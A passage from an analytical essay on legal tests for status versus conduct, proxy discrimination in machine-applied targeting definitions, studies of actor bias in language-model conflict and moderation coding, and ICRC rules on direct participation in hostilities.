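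This helps explain why the Court held back, but it doesn't show the complaints are wrong, and McJunkin thinks many of these practices need reform. His division is also useful outside the courts, because each fault needs a different repair. A rule that lists the sleeping fighter's brother for being his brother selects by status, and its author has to remove kinship from it. A rule against paying the Front includes the shopkeeper who pays under threat, so it needs an exception for threats. A rule that lists everyone who uses the Front's mountain path includes villagers walking to market. They use the path voluntarily and do no harm, so the rule's author has to name a narrower act.

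### Turning a status into an act

A legislator can get around the ban by punishing people with a status for something they all have to do. Sotomayor wrote that, on the majority's reasoning, California could have saved its law by prohibiting "being an addict and breathing". A court might still reject that version, since breathing isn't a voluntary act in the usual legal sense, but the legislator could choose a voluntary act instead, such as buying food. Nearly every addict would soon break a law against "being an addict and buying food".

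McJunkin answers that a law against conduct can also be redescribed as a law against a status. Anyone can call a law against murder a law against the status of being a murderer, and nobody objects to the murder law on that ground. Sotomayor distinguished *Grants Pass* from *Powell* by saying that sleeping outside defines homelessness, whereas getting drunk is a voluntary act that alcoholism can make involuntary. McJunkin doesn't see the difference, because one could equally say that getting drunk defines alcoholism. The definition of homelessness also doesn't fit well, since nearly two thirds of homeless people in the United States sleep in some kind of shelter, and one of the original plaintiffs sometimes slept outside the city to avoid a ticket.

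The wording of a law can't settle whether it punishes a status. A more useful test is whether someone with the status can obey the law without first losing the status. A felon can obey a law against felons having guns by not having a gun, while remaining a felon. An addict can't obey a law against addicts buying food while remaining an addict, because he can't stop buying food. Everyone can obey the law against murder, because nobody is a murderer before killing someone.

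The homeless person sleeping outside is harder to classify. The trial court found that she could lawfully sleep on public land only if she lay on the ground in her clothes and kept her belongings elsewhere. Whether that counts as a real option is a matter of degree, and Gorsuch's worry about where judges would draw the line applies here too. But the test still identifies the clear cases, including the food law, however carefully a legislator words it.

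### What this means for a definition that a machine applies

Someone who writes a definition for a machine can create the same loophole by accident. Suppose an army forbids its engineers from targeting men for coming from the Front's home valley. An engineer then writes a rule that selects any man whose phone spent at least 20 of the past 30 nights there. Almost every man who lives in the valley meets this rule, even though it looks like a rule about conduct and is easy to check against data.

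The engineer can find the problem by counting the harmless people the rule would select. If 2,000 men live in the valley and 60 of them work for the Front, the rule about nights selects nearly all of the other 1,940. A rule that selects men who carried a weapon at a Front roadblock in the past 30 days might miss some of the 60, but it would exclude most of the others. A resident can also avoid being selected under that rule without moving away.

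Exceptions are less useful to an AI system than to a court. Gorsuch could leave hard cases to defences such as necessity partly because a defendant can tell a judge that she had nowhere else to go. A man on a list for air strikes gets no hearing before the attack. The system may also lack the relevant data. A camera can record a blanket, but not whether the person under it has a home. If the system can't tell whether an act was avoidable, its author should leave that act out of the definition or give the decision to a person who can find out.

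The time limit in a conduct rule also keeps an act from turning into a status. Someone with a high score for membership is much like California's addict, because he stays on the list until the data about him change. The roadblock rule drops a man 30 days after he last carried a weapon there, without his having to prove that he has changed.

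## When a rule about conduct picks out an identity

A rule that selects men who have slept 20 nights in the Front's home valley is based on conduct, but it selects nearly every man who lives there. The nights are a proxy, a feature that stands in for another because the two tend to occur together. Other proxies are harder to notice. If the people of the valley have their own festival, dialect or style of dress, a rule based on any of these would also select them, perhaps without its author realizing it.

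Judges have dealt with conduct rules that pick out an identity mainly in discrimination law, which covers jobs, schools and public services rather than armed force. American judges have tended to ask why the rule-maker singled out the conduct. The EU's highest court looks at the rule's wording and whom it affects.

### Yarmulkes and abortion clinics

The best-known remark on the subject comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993). Operation Rescue, an anti-abortion group, organised demonstrations that blocked access to clinics. Clinics around Washington, D.C. sued under an 1871 civil rights law that required them to show a discriminatory purpose aimed at a class of people. They argued that opposing abortion amounts to discrimination against women.

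Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that an attack on an act can be an attack on a group. "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews," he wrote, referring to the skullcap worn by observant Jewish men. But he thought a court could presume an intent to target a group only if all or most of the people who do the act belong to that group and there is no rational ground for objecting to the act. Only women have abortions, but in his view people have "common and respectable reasons" for opposing abortion that don't depend on any opinion of women.

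Scalia also refused to treat "women seeking abortion" as a class. He reasoned that otherwise, anyone obstructed from doing something could claim discrimination by defining a class as the people who want to do it. Similarly, a rule that mentions bombing doesn't make bombers an identity group.

Scalia took the test of purpose from an earlier case about a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans preference for jobs. The Court upheld the law even though more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. Challengers had to show that the legislature acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

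A test based only on purpose works poorly for a system that learns from data. A training procedure has no motives, and the engineers may never look at which features it relies on. The test therefore gives little basis for objecting to a proxy that nobody chose, however lopsided its results.

### Conduct that defines a group

Texas once made certain sexual acts a crime between two people of the same sex but not between a man and a woman. In *Lawrence v. Texas*, the Supreme Court struck the law down on grounds of privacy and liberty. O'Connor (2003) agreed with the result but relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, in an opinion no other justice joined.

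Texas argued that it discriminated only against conduct. O'Connor answered that the conduct was "closely correlated with being homosexual" and that the law was therefore directed at gay people as a class. The law also affected people who were never prosecuted. In Texas, calling someone homosexual was automatically slander because the word implied a crime, and the state had conceded that the law authorized discrimination in employment, family matters and housing.

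Correlation can't be the whole argument, since planting the Front's bombs is also closely correlated with belonging to the Front. O'Connor added that Texas allowed other couples to do the same thing, and that its only stated reason for the difference was moral disapproval. She left open whether a law banning these acts for all couples would be constitutional, but was confident that it "would not long stand" in a democracy, because the majority would have to live under it too. Armies rarely live under their own targeting rules, so people on a foreign target list don't have that protection.

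The U.S. Supreme Court's *Christian Legal Society Chapter of University of California v. Martinez* (2010) concerned a student society that excluded anyone who engaged in "unrepentant homosexual conduct". The society believed that sex belongs only in a marriage between a man and a woman. This principle also forbids sex between unmarried straight students, but they can marry and then have sex, whereas it never allows gay students to have sex with a partner of the same sex. Hastings, a public law school in California, refused to recognise the society because its bylaws excluded students based on religion and sexual orientation.

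The Court upheld the school's policy by five votes to four. Recognised groups had to accept any student, regardless of status or beliefs, so the school didn't have to work out whether a group was rejecting people for what they did or for who they were. Someone defining a target group can't avoid that question by including everyone, because everyone would then be a target.

### Headscarves at work

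EU employment law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates directly by treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as religion. Discrimination is indirect if an apparently neutral rule puts people of a particular religion at a disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Someone who challenges a rule as indirect discrimination doesn't have to prove a hostile purpose.

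Samira Achbita, a receptionist for G4S in Belgium, told her managers that she would start wearing an Islamic headscarf. G4S had an unwritten ban on visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief, and it dismissed her the day before a written version took effect. In *Achbita v G4S Secure Solutions NV* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found no direct discrimination, because the ban covered all such beliefs equally. It left the Belgian courts to decide whether the ban discriminated indirectly, and told them to check whether G4S could have offered her a job out of customers' sight.

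The Court of Justice of the European Union's *IX v WABE eV and MH Müller Handels GmbH v MJ* (2021) dealt with two more bans, both in Germany. WABE, which runs day care centres, had suspended a carer for wearing a headscarf and had made another employee take off a cross. The court again found no direct discrimination, reasoning that anyone may have a religion or belief. But statistically the ban affected almost only Muslim women, so WABE had to justify it. The employer had to show a genuine need beyond a wish to appear neutral, apply the ban consistently and limit it to what was strictly necessary.

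The drugstore chain MH Müller banned only large and conspicuous signs of belief, which the Court of Justice considered more suspect than a ban on all visible signs. A rule about large signs may be "inextricably linked" to religions that require a head covering. It would then be direct discrimination, which an employer can't justify by a neutrality policy. Training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law, describe an inextricably linked criterion as one that can affect only members of the protected group. A tax on yarmulkes nearly fits that description, whatever the reason for the tax.

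The drugstore case shows that making a conduct rule more specific can make it pick out an identity. Suppose an army lists men who carry a weapon at a Front roadblock, and an analyst narrows this to men who carry a curved knife there. If only one clan makes and wears such knives, the narrower rule leaves out fighters from other clans but still lists every man of that clan who passes through on his way to market.

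### Deleting ethnicity from the data

Deleting the column that records ethnicity does not guarantee that a system will ignore ethnicity, because other features may encode the same information.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 residents belong to a minority. Take three features: living in a certain district, using a certain language on the phone, and paying regularly at a certain shop. Each applies to 80 per cent of the minority and 20 per cent of everyone else, and within each population the three are independent. The district alone reveals little, since 160 minority residents and 160 others live there. But someone with all three features almost certainly belongs to the minority:

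(200 × 0.8³) ÷ (200 × 0.8³ + 800 × 0.2³) = 102.4 ÷ 108.8 ≈ 94 per cent

In real data the features would overlap, so each new one would add less information, but an intelligence agency may have hundreds of them. If most of the labelled fighters come from the minority, any combination of features that identifies the minority also helps to predict the label, so training will give that combination weight even though nobody has labelled people as members of the minority.

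Deleting the ethnicity column also makes the problem harder to find. Engineers can test whether the remaining features reveal ethnicity by training a second model to predict it from them, but they need the true answers to check the predictions. It makes more sense to keep ethnicity out of the scoring system and store the column separately for testing.

### Who receives the false flags

A rule about a single behaviour can also pick out an identity. Suppose 20 of the 200 minority residents are fighters and none of the other 800 residents are. The system flags anyone who switches off their phone every Thursday evening. Fighters do this to avoid tracking, but many other minority residents do it because they are at prayer.

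| | Residents | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority, fighters | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Minority, not fighters | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 178 | 822 |

Of the 160 false flags, 120 (75 per cent) fall on the minority, which makes up only 18 per cent of the residents who aren't fighters (180 of 980). An innocent member of the minority has a 67 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 5 per cent for any other innocent resident.

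Overall, this feature flags 90 per cent of fighters and only 16 per cent of non-fighters, but most of that contrast comes from ethnicity. Within the minority, 90 per cent of fighters switch off their phones, and so do 67 per cent of non-fighters. A flag therefore raises the chance that a minority resident is a fighter only from 10 per cent to 13 per cent.

The whole list is hardly more accurate than openly selecting people by ethnicity. About 10.1 per cent of the people on it are fighters (18 of 178), compared with 10 per cent (20 of 200) if the army listed every member of the minority.

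### Two checks

A rule is more likely to be really about conduct if someone outside the group who did the same thing would also end up on the list, and a member of the group who didn't do it would stay off.

The Texas law fails the outsider check because it banned acts between two men that were legal between a man and a woman. A rule that lists the sleeping fighter's brother just because they are related fails the member check. A learned score also fails the member check if a man's district and surname are enough to put him over the threshold, whatever he does.

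The phone rule passes both tests. It flags all 40 outsiders who switch off their phones and none of the 62 minority residents who leave them on. Even the yarmulke tax passes, at least formally, because a Christian who wore a yarmulke would have to pay and a bareheaded Jew would not.

The outsider check misses acts that outsiders have little reason to do, and it misses selective enforcement, as with the camping ban in Grants Pass. Researchers can run the check as an experiment by changing the actor and keeping the act the same, but this only tests how a system treats cases already in its data. If the army collects phone records only in minority districts, the 40 outsiders will never appear in that data.

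A rule that uses ethnicity can also affect people outside the ethnic group. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release, describes a Danish law that aims to reduce the share of public family housing in "transformation areas". One criterion for these areas is that more than half the residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The law can therefore affect tenants of Danish descent in these areas, even though a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up helps determine whether the law applies. According to Agence Europe's *Public housing in Denmark*, the court ruled that the law may amount to ethnic discrimination, depending on circumstances the national court must assess.

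The member check doesn't measure what a member would have to give up to avoid the act. People disagree about how to weigh that loss. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, quotes one view from the headscarf litigation that employees can choose how they practise their religion and may have to moderate it at work. Advocate General Sharpston, who advised the EU court, took the opposite view, calling religious identity an "integral part of that person's very being". The minority residents could stay off the list by giving up Thursday prayers, but if Sharpston is right, asking them to do so is no more reasonable than asking them to change their skin colour. They would also need to know the rule, which an army has good reason to keep secret.

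A proxy can pass both checks, so anyone testing a rule also needs the counts in the table, especially the false flags in each population. But the counts don't show whether whoever wrote the rule had a good reason to base it on that act.

### When the correlated act is the harmful one

The act a rule is meant to stop can be common in one group. All 20 fighters in the example belong to the minority, so even a perfect list would contain nobody else. If a rule selected only people who had fired on a village, the list's ethnic make-up would match that of the shooters. Dropping the rule because everyone on the list belonged to one minority would leave the villagers unprotected, and some of them may belong to the same minority.

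This reply is sound, and it resembles Scalia's answer to the clinics. But his standard is too easy to meet for a target list, because a government can nearly always find a respectable reason to object to an act. The EU court's requirement that the employer show a genuine need is a better model. Under it, an army would have to show what harm the act does and that a narrower rule wouldn't prevent that harm equally well.

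The reply also works only if the act itself is the criterion. Switching off a phone harms nobody, so the army can defend the phone rule only by treating the act as evidence that someone is a fighter. That evidence is weak, because 87 per cent of flagged minority residents aren't fighters.

A rule about a seriously harmful act can still mislead if it covers only one group's version of the act. Suppose a militia from the majority also fires on villages, but the list covers only shootings by the Front. An army at war with the Front but not the militia has an obvious reason for the difference, but a police force with a duty to protect every village would need a different reason.

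## Do language models judge the act or the actor?

A list that covers shootings by the Front but not by the militia treats the same act differently depending on who did it, and anyone can see that by reading the list. When a language model applies a rule that mentions only the act, the actor may still influence the verdict, but this is harder to spot. Researchers can look for it with a counterfactual test, in which they change who did the act in a description, keep everything else the same, and count how often the verdict changes.

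Suppose a model sorts news reports into attacks on civilians and other events. In one report, three fighters from the Front stop a bus and shoot the driver. In a second, otherwise identical report, three soldiers do it. If the model labels only the first as an attack on civilians, its label depended on who did the shooting.

### When a changed verdict is a mistake

Sometimes the verdict should change when the actor does. The Pakistan codebook discussed earlier applies its terrorism label only to groups outside the state, so a coder following it has to drop the label when soldiers replace the Front. A changed verdict is a mistake only if the change of actor makes no difference under the definition.

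Swapping the actor can also change the act. Police who hold a man at a checkpoint may be making a lawful arrest, while the Front's men would be kidnapping him. Shooting a bus driver is a better test case because he is a civilian whoever shoots him.

Language models also change their answers after edits that shouldn't matter, so the test needs a baseline. If replacing the Front with soldiers changes 30 verdicts out of 200, but replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" changes 25, the actor probably has little effect. But if 28 of the 30 changed verdicts are harsher on the Front, the model is biased against it. An even split could mean the model is unstable or its bias depends on the situation.

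Producing realistic pairs is difficult. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used language models to write them. Under one of its prompts, the model must change the social group and keep the same level of toxicity, but may also change other words so that the sentence makes sense. The result may be more natural, but the pair then differs in more than the group.

### Battles and attacks on civilians in West Africa

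*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) compared six models with the human coders of ACLED, a widely used database of political violence. Four were small general-purpose models. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, had extra training on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The test used 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. Half involved state actors, such as the army and police, and half non-state actors, such as rebels and communal militias. The models had to put each event in one of six categories, including battles and violence against civilians.

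In the table, the actor gap is the share of state events that a model labelled as violence against civilians, minus the same share for non-state events. A negative gap means that the model applied the label to state events less often.

| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Actor gap, Nigeria | Battles labelled violence against civilians, Nigeria | The same error, Cameroon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
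| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | −18.2 points | 11.25% | 18.29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | −36.4 points | 6.11% | 10.32% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | −32.3 points | 0.73% | 4.72% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | −32.7 points | 1.22% | 4.13% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | −30.7 points | 0.98% | 0.59% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | −31.7 points | 0.24% | 0.29% |

Gemma's errors were the most lopsided. In Cameroon it labelled 62 of 339 battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Muki and Owolabi call this "false illegitimation", because they treat battles as legitimate and attacks on civilians as illegitimate. The figure combines battles by all actors, so it doesn't show a bias against any of them. The prompt listed the categories without defining them, so the general models had to infer how ACLED distinguishes them. The two adapted models were trained on ACLED's labels, and together they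 made Gemma's mistake only three times in Cameroon.

The actor gap seems to answer the question more directly. Muki and Owolabi conclude that state actors were up to 31.7 percentage points less likely than non-state actors to receive a violence label "in identical tactical contexts". That figure is AfroConfliLLAMA's result for Nigeria. Their abstract gives 36.5 per cent when discussing the adapted models, but the closest figure in the detailed results is 36.4 points, for the general Llama model.

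However, the gap comes from comparing 500 events involving state actors with 500 different events involving non-state actors. If rebels and militias attacked civilians in a larger share of their events, even a perfect model would show a gap.

The accuracy figures suggest that most of AfroConfliLLAMA's 31.7-point gap was already in the human labels. The model disagreed with the human coders on 30 of the 1,000 Nigerian events (3 per cent). Even if all 30 errors widened the gap, they would add only 6 points (30 ÷ 500), so the human labels must contain a gap of at least 25.7 points. Gemma's 18.2-point gap is further from the human labels than AfroConfliLLAMA's, even though it looks like the fairest result in the table. The coders may have favoured the state, but this comparison can't show that because it treats their labels as correct.

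Error rates are better evidence, because they compare events that the coders labelled alike. Among Nigerian events labelled violence against civilians, Mistral missed those involving state actors 22.5 percentage points more often than the other events. Among events without that label, Llama wrongly applied it to non-state actors 17.7 points more often than to state actors. The extra training cut this difference to 0.8 points in AfroConfliLLAMA, but that model missed violence by state actors 6.6 points more often than violence by non-state actors, a difference the original Llama didn't have. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT wrongly applied the label to state actors 8.4 points more often than to non-state actors.

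Muki and Owolabi also edited the reports, and they describe replacing police with an unidentified armed group, which would change the actor. But the substitutions in their results replace one term for state forces with another, such as "security forces" with "military", and none changed the labels significantly more often than neutral edits did. The study therefore doesn't show whether the labels change when soldiers replace rebels in the same report.

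Loaded phrases had a larger effect. In Nigeria, adding phrases such as "unprovoked" or "using excessive force" changed 34.2 per cent of OLMo's labels and 26.3 per cent of Mistral's. The study's highest figure, 66.7 per cent for adding "violating human rights" to a Cameroonian report, comes from only six trials. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since "unprovoked" suggests that the victims weren't fighting. The extra training made the models' labels much more stable, and AfroConfliBERT's didn't change under any edit in Cameroon.

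When an edit changed a general model's label, the model's explanation gave the added words as the reason in at most 18.2 per cent of cases, so asking a model for its reasons is a poor way to find out whether the actor influenced its label.

Putting labelled examples in the prompt had mixed effects. With five examples, Llama's two kinds of error became equally common in Cameroon, but the share of battles that OLMo mislabelled rose from 4.1 to 11.2 per cent. The examples may also have linked violence against civilians to one type of actor, since the perpetrators in all five listed examples of it are soldiers, police or other security forces.

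### Tests that change the person

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) comes closer to a real actor swap. It tested eleven language models on emergency scenarios in English and Mandarin, with cues about the religion of the person involved. When someone with a Muslim-coded appearance left a bag near a subway, nine models escalated the response in English and eight in Mandarin. The same cue led to a weaker response when the person loitered near a monument or asked for directions, although a few models accounted for most of that effect. An average across scenarios could hide both effects because they are in opposite directions.

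The bag scenario fits a stereotype that *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) measured by giving models a topic and letting them choose the group. When the topic was terrorism, the models chose Arabs more than 80 per cent of the time in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language, while an even split would have given 20 per cent. This association could affect how a model judges a particular act, but the experiment didn't test that.

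Identity also affects models' judgments outside security settings. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) varied the gender, pronouns and make-up of groups in sentences while keeping their meaning fixed, and found systematic differences in which sentences the models labelled as fair.

In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) also varied race, age and US county, but as traits of the person each model was told to answer as. They described ten everyday conflicts to the models. Their results concern how a model responds when it plays a 15-year-old, for example, not how it would judge a 15-year-old who hit someone.

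Myers and Gao's method is still useful for actor swaps. When they offered ten possible reactions, every model chose the most passive ones, whatever the persona. They then measured how probable each model found various ready-made replies. A violent reply was the most probable in 13 per cent of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 77 per cent for a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, and its probability varied with the persona. These probabilities depend partly on the wording of the replies, so they don't measure a general tendency to violence. But they show that a test can miss an effect if it counts only final answers. For example, swapping the actor might raise a score from 60 to 75, which wouldn't change the verdict at a threshold of 80 but would if the threshold were lowered to 70.

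### How far a written definition steers a model

If a model has to guess what a category means, a more exact definition might bring its verdicts closer to what the author intended. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The models received either written instructions or examples of Bluesky's earlier decisions.

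Adding specific rules and exceptions to the short category descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought their verdicts closer to the human labels. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy, while Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful posts found, and a perfect score is 1. Gemini scored 0.59 with the best set of examples, but at nearly three times the cost. Fewer than 30 of the sampled posts were harmful, so small differences between scores mean little. Even with the full policy, 45 per cent of Gemini's flags were wrong.

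Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues filled the gap in the definition with rules from Hive, the supplier that automates some of Bluesky's labels. When they asked two of the models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts Bluesky had already moderated, each cited only about half of the 177 rules. The models also interpreted the same policy differently. One labelled a crude insult involving Christ as intolerance towards Christians, while another labelled it as rude language.

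A model can agree with human labels without following the definition, since it may already associate the category's name with the right cases. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on identifying who did what to whom in news reports. A fuller codebook raised the average F1 score from 0.46 to 0.63. One of its added rules classifies sending peacekeepers to help as aid rather than military mobilisation, so the label depends on the troops' purpose. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21 per cent of the answers, although overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

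*Codebook LLMs* (2024) used a harder test, which moves the definitions to different labels. If the definition of a rally is moved to the label "march", a model that follows the definitions should label a rally as a march. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely did so. On US protest reports, Mistral 7B kept the original label 56 per cent of the time and followed the new definition 11 per cent of the time. Further training on human-labelled data made the models use the original labels more in every case, but didn't reliably make them follow the new definitions.

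Mistral followed new definitions much better when its examples matched them. Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a new label and gave Mistral examples that still had the old labels. Its F1 score under the new definitions was only about 0.02. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset.

These swaps are artificial, and a human coder might also make mistakes if a rally suddenly counted as a march. Mishra and colleagues swapped existing categories and didn't test new boundaries between them, and they used open models that may follow instructions less well than the strongest current ones. Still, their results suggest that if an army changes its definition from "member of the Front" to "carried a weapon at a Front roadblock in the past 30 days" but keeps its old labelled examples, the system may go on selecting members. The army would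 have to relabel the examples and then check cases that only one of the two definitions covers, such as the cook and a hired guard who doesn't belong to the Front.

These experiments don't show whether a definition based only on conduct makes a model less sensitive to who the actor is. He et al. suggest swapping the actors' roles in future work, and Majumdar et al. leave bias between groups for later study. A direct test would be to run the same actor swaps twice, once with only the category names and once with an exact conduct rule, and compare how many verdicts change.

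### From labelled reports to people

Even a model that passed that experiment might treat people unequally once its labels fed into a target list. In the text studies, someone has already established and written down who did what, but a system that acts on people has to work that out from phones, cameras and informants. If it attributes the fighter's ambush to his brother, judging the ambush neutrally won't protect the brother.

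A person's chance of being wrongly listed also depends on how many reports there are about them. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless reports, whoever they are about, and one flag is enough to put a person on the list. An innocent man with one report in the database has a 5 per cent chance of being listed. If the police watch his neighbourhood closely and file 20 reports about him, his chance rises to 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming that the errors are independent. Swapping the names in the reports would not reveal this inequality, because the model treats each report the same way and the inequality comes from how many reports the police write about each man.

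## Combatant status, direct participation and membership of armed groups

The law of war defines lawful targets by identity for regular armies and by conduct for civilians. An army may attack a man once it knows he is an enemy soldier, without knowing whether he has ever fired a shot. Before attacking a civilian, it has to know what he is doing at that moment. People who fight for an armed group such as the Front don't fit either definition well, and lawyers disagree about which rule should cover them.

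### Why an enemy may attack a sleeping soldier

According to the US Department of Defense, soldiers remain lawful targets while they queue for a meal, relax or sleep. One reason, according to its law of war manual, is that commanders can give any soldier a combat role at any time, whatever his usual job.

Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight regain their protection, and army medics and chaplains generally have it from the start. Any other soldier remains a target until he leaves active duty, regardless of his own conduct.

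In return for being lawful targets, soldiers in a war between states have "combatant privilege", the right to fight. An enemy that captures them can't prosecute them for ordinary acts of war, such as shooting at its troops. A civilian who did the same could be tried for murder. The ICRC stresses that losing protection from attack is a consequence of military necessity, not a penalty for crime.

Civilians, by contrast, may not be attacked unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and they lose this protection only "for such time" as they do so. This rule appears in two treaties of 1977, the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined the first, but Schmitt, in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, considers it beyond dispute that the rule is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have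 joined the treaties. Neither treaty defines "direct part".

### The ICRC's three tests

Between 2003 and 2008, the ICRC held five meetings, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, to define direct participation in hostilities. Its legal adviser Nils Melzer then wrote the *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer 2009), which isn't binding law. Schmitt, who took part in the meetings, reports that a significant number of experts, himself included, withdrew their names because they disliked the draft, and that the ICRC then published it without naming any of them.

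An act has to pass three tests to count as direct participation. Each failing example below fails the test in its own row.

| Test | What it requires | An act that passes | An act that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of harm | The act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or property that the law protects | Shelling a village, even if there are no soldiers in it | Cutting off a village's electricity without affecting any army |
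| Direct causation | The act causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of an operation that does | Driving ammunition to a position at the front that is firing | Driving ammunition from a factory to a port |
| Belligerent nexus | The purpose of the act is to support one side by harming the other | Blocking a road so that insurgents can escape from the soldiers behind them | Blocking the same road while fleeing from the fighting |

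The harm doesn't have to be physical. A civilian who guards captured soldiers so that their comrades can't free them passes the first test, even if nobody gets hurt. Likely harm is enough, even if it never happens.

Physical distance matters little for causation. A person steering an armed drone from far away takes a direct part, and so do the people who mark its target, handle the radio or control the missile, because the strike is a joint operation. A cook for troops within range of enemy guns does not take a direct part. In both ammunition examples the enemy may destroy the truck, but if the truck is on the road to the port, the enemy has to count the driver's probable death as harm to a civilian. If that harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, the attack is unlawful.

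The third test also protects people who defend themselves. A villager who shoots at soldiers to stop them from looting or raping causes military harm directly, but isn't trying to help the other side win. If his shots counted as direct participation, the soldiers could lawfully kill him for resisting their crime.

Schmitt accepts the general outline of the tests but finds the first two too narrow. He argues that strengthening one side can matter as much as harming the other, and points to the home-made bombs that were then causing more casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan than anything else. He also says that none of the experts proposed "one causal step" as the limit. In his example, a civilian reports troop movements to an intelligence centre. Its analysts inform a planning team, which may wait before ordering an attack. Schmitt is sure that the civilian took a direct part, even though the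 report is several steps from the harm. The ICRC's allowance for integral parts of a joint operation may already cover the civilian, as long as the report is part of a particular operation.

The disagreement over the bomb-maker is more serious. Schmitt compares him to a lookout, because insurgents often assemble bombs close to the fighting and use them soon afterwards. The ICRC compares him to a worker in a munitions factory. But it counts preparing weapons for a specific attack as direct participation, so the dispute is mostly about bombs built before anyone has planned where to use them.

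The experts also disagreed about voluntary human shields, civilians who deliberately stand near a military target to protect it. Under the ICRC's guidance, a crowd that stops infantry from crossing a bridge may be taking a direct part in hostilities, because it is a physical obstacle. If the bridge is instead the target of an air strike, the crowd can only obstruct the attack legally, by raising the expected number of civilian deaths enough to make the strike unlawful. The ICRC thinks this causes military harm too indirectly to count as direct participation. Schmitt replies that an attacker can clear away a physical obstacle but can do nothing about a legal one. He says that those who share his view want only to leave the shields out of the calculation of civilian harm, not to shoot them. Just Security notes that Melzer defended the ICRC's distinction in a published reply to Schmitt. A clear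 advantage of the distinction is that civilians don't lose their legal protection merely because it restrains an attacker.

### The revolving door

Suppose a farmer attacks soldiers every night and works in his fields every day. If he is a civilian, he loses his protection each time he sets out and regains it once he is home and has put his rifle away. Critics call this the "revolving door". Schmitt objects that insurgents rely on surprise, and that a mine may explode long after the person who planted it has left. An army's best chance is often to find the insurgents' hideout, but this rule protects them there, even though the soldiers they fight can be attacked at any time.

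The ICRC calls the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. A civilian's past attacks don't reliably predict whether he will attack again, and soldiers watching a village at night can't tell which farmers have fought repeatedly and intend to do so again. Even while a farmer who has fought is protected from attack, the authorities can arrest him at home and try him for what he did.

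But the ICRC doesn't extend this protection to organised armed groups. Anyone with a lasting combat role in such a group, which the ICRC calls a continuous combat function, stops being a civilian, and the enemy may attack him at any time until he gives up the role. Without this rule, the ICRC reasons, armed groups would have a large advantage over regular armies and a strong incentive to farm by day and fight by night. Armies would eventually lose confidence in the law and stretch or ignore it.

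Membership depends on a person's role because armed groups rarely enlist people formally or wear uniforms consistently. The ICRC rejects "abstract affiliation" and family ties as criteria because they invite error and abuse. A role also starts and ends at different times from an act. Someone whom a group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight can have a combat function before his first attack. But a recruit who goes home after basic training and resumes civilian life is like a reservist, and remains a civilian until the group calls him back.

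The Front's sleeping fighter is therefore a lawful target because he has a standing role and will go out again when the commander sends for him, not simply because he took part in last week's ambush. Suppose a neighbour joined the same ambush on his own, out of anger at the soldiers, then hid his rifle and went back to work. Under the guidance, the enemy may not attack him while he sleeps, even though he did the same thing on the same night.

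An army that has only film of the ambush can't tell the two men apart. Schmitt raises this problem by asking how an attacker could know whether someone's participation was occasional. The ICRC presumes that a person is protected if there is doubt, so the film alone wouldn't justify attacking either man once he is home. The army would need evidence of a lasting role, such as orders from the commander or a part in several earlier ambushes. This makes the army's task harder, but without such evidence it would be treating one act as proof of a status.

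Boothby (2012) objects that the ICRC gives civilians who fight regularly an unjustified privilege over the soldiers they fight. Schmitt would remove the revolving door for these civilians. In his view, a civilian who takes a direct part remains a target until he clearly opts out, either by staying away from the fighting for a long time or by some act of withdrawal. The civilian bears the risk that soldiers will reasonably fail to notice he has stopped, because he had no right to fight.

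The debate may affect fewer people than it seems to. A man who joins the Front's ambushes every week almost certainly coordinates with its fighters, and the ICRC accepts repeated participation as evidence of a combat function. The two approaches differ mainly over people who fight often but alone and people who have fought once or twice. Schmitt's rule is harsh on the second group, since the neighbour could be open to attack for months after fighting in anger on a single night.

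### Two cooks

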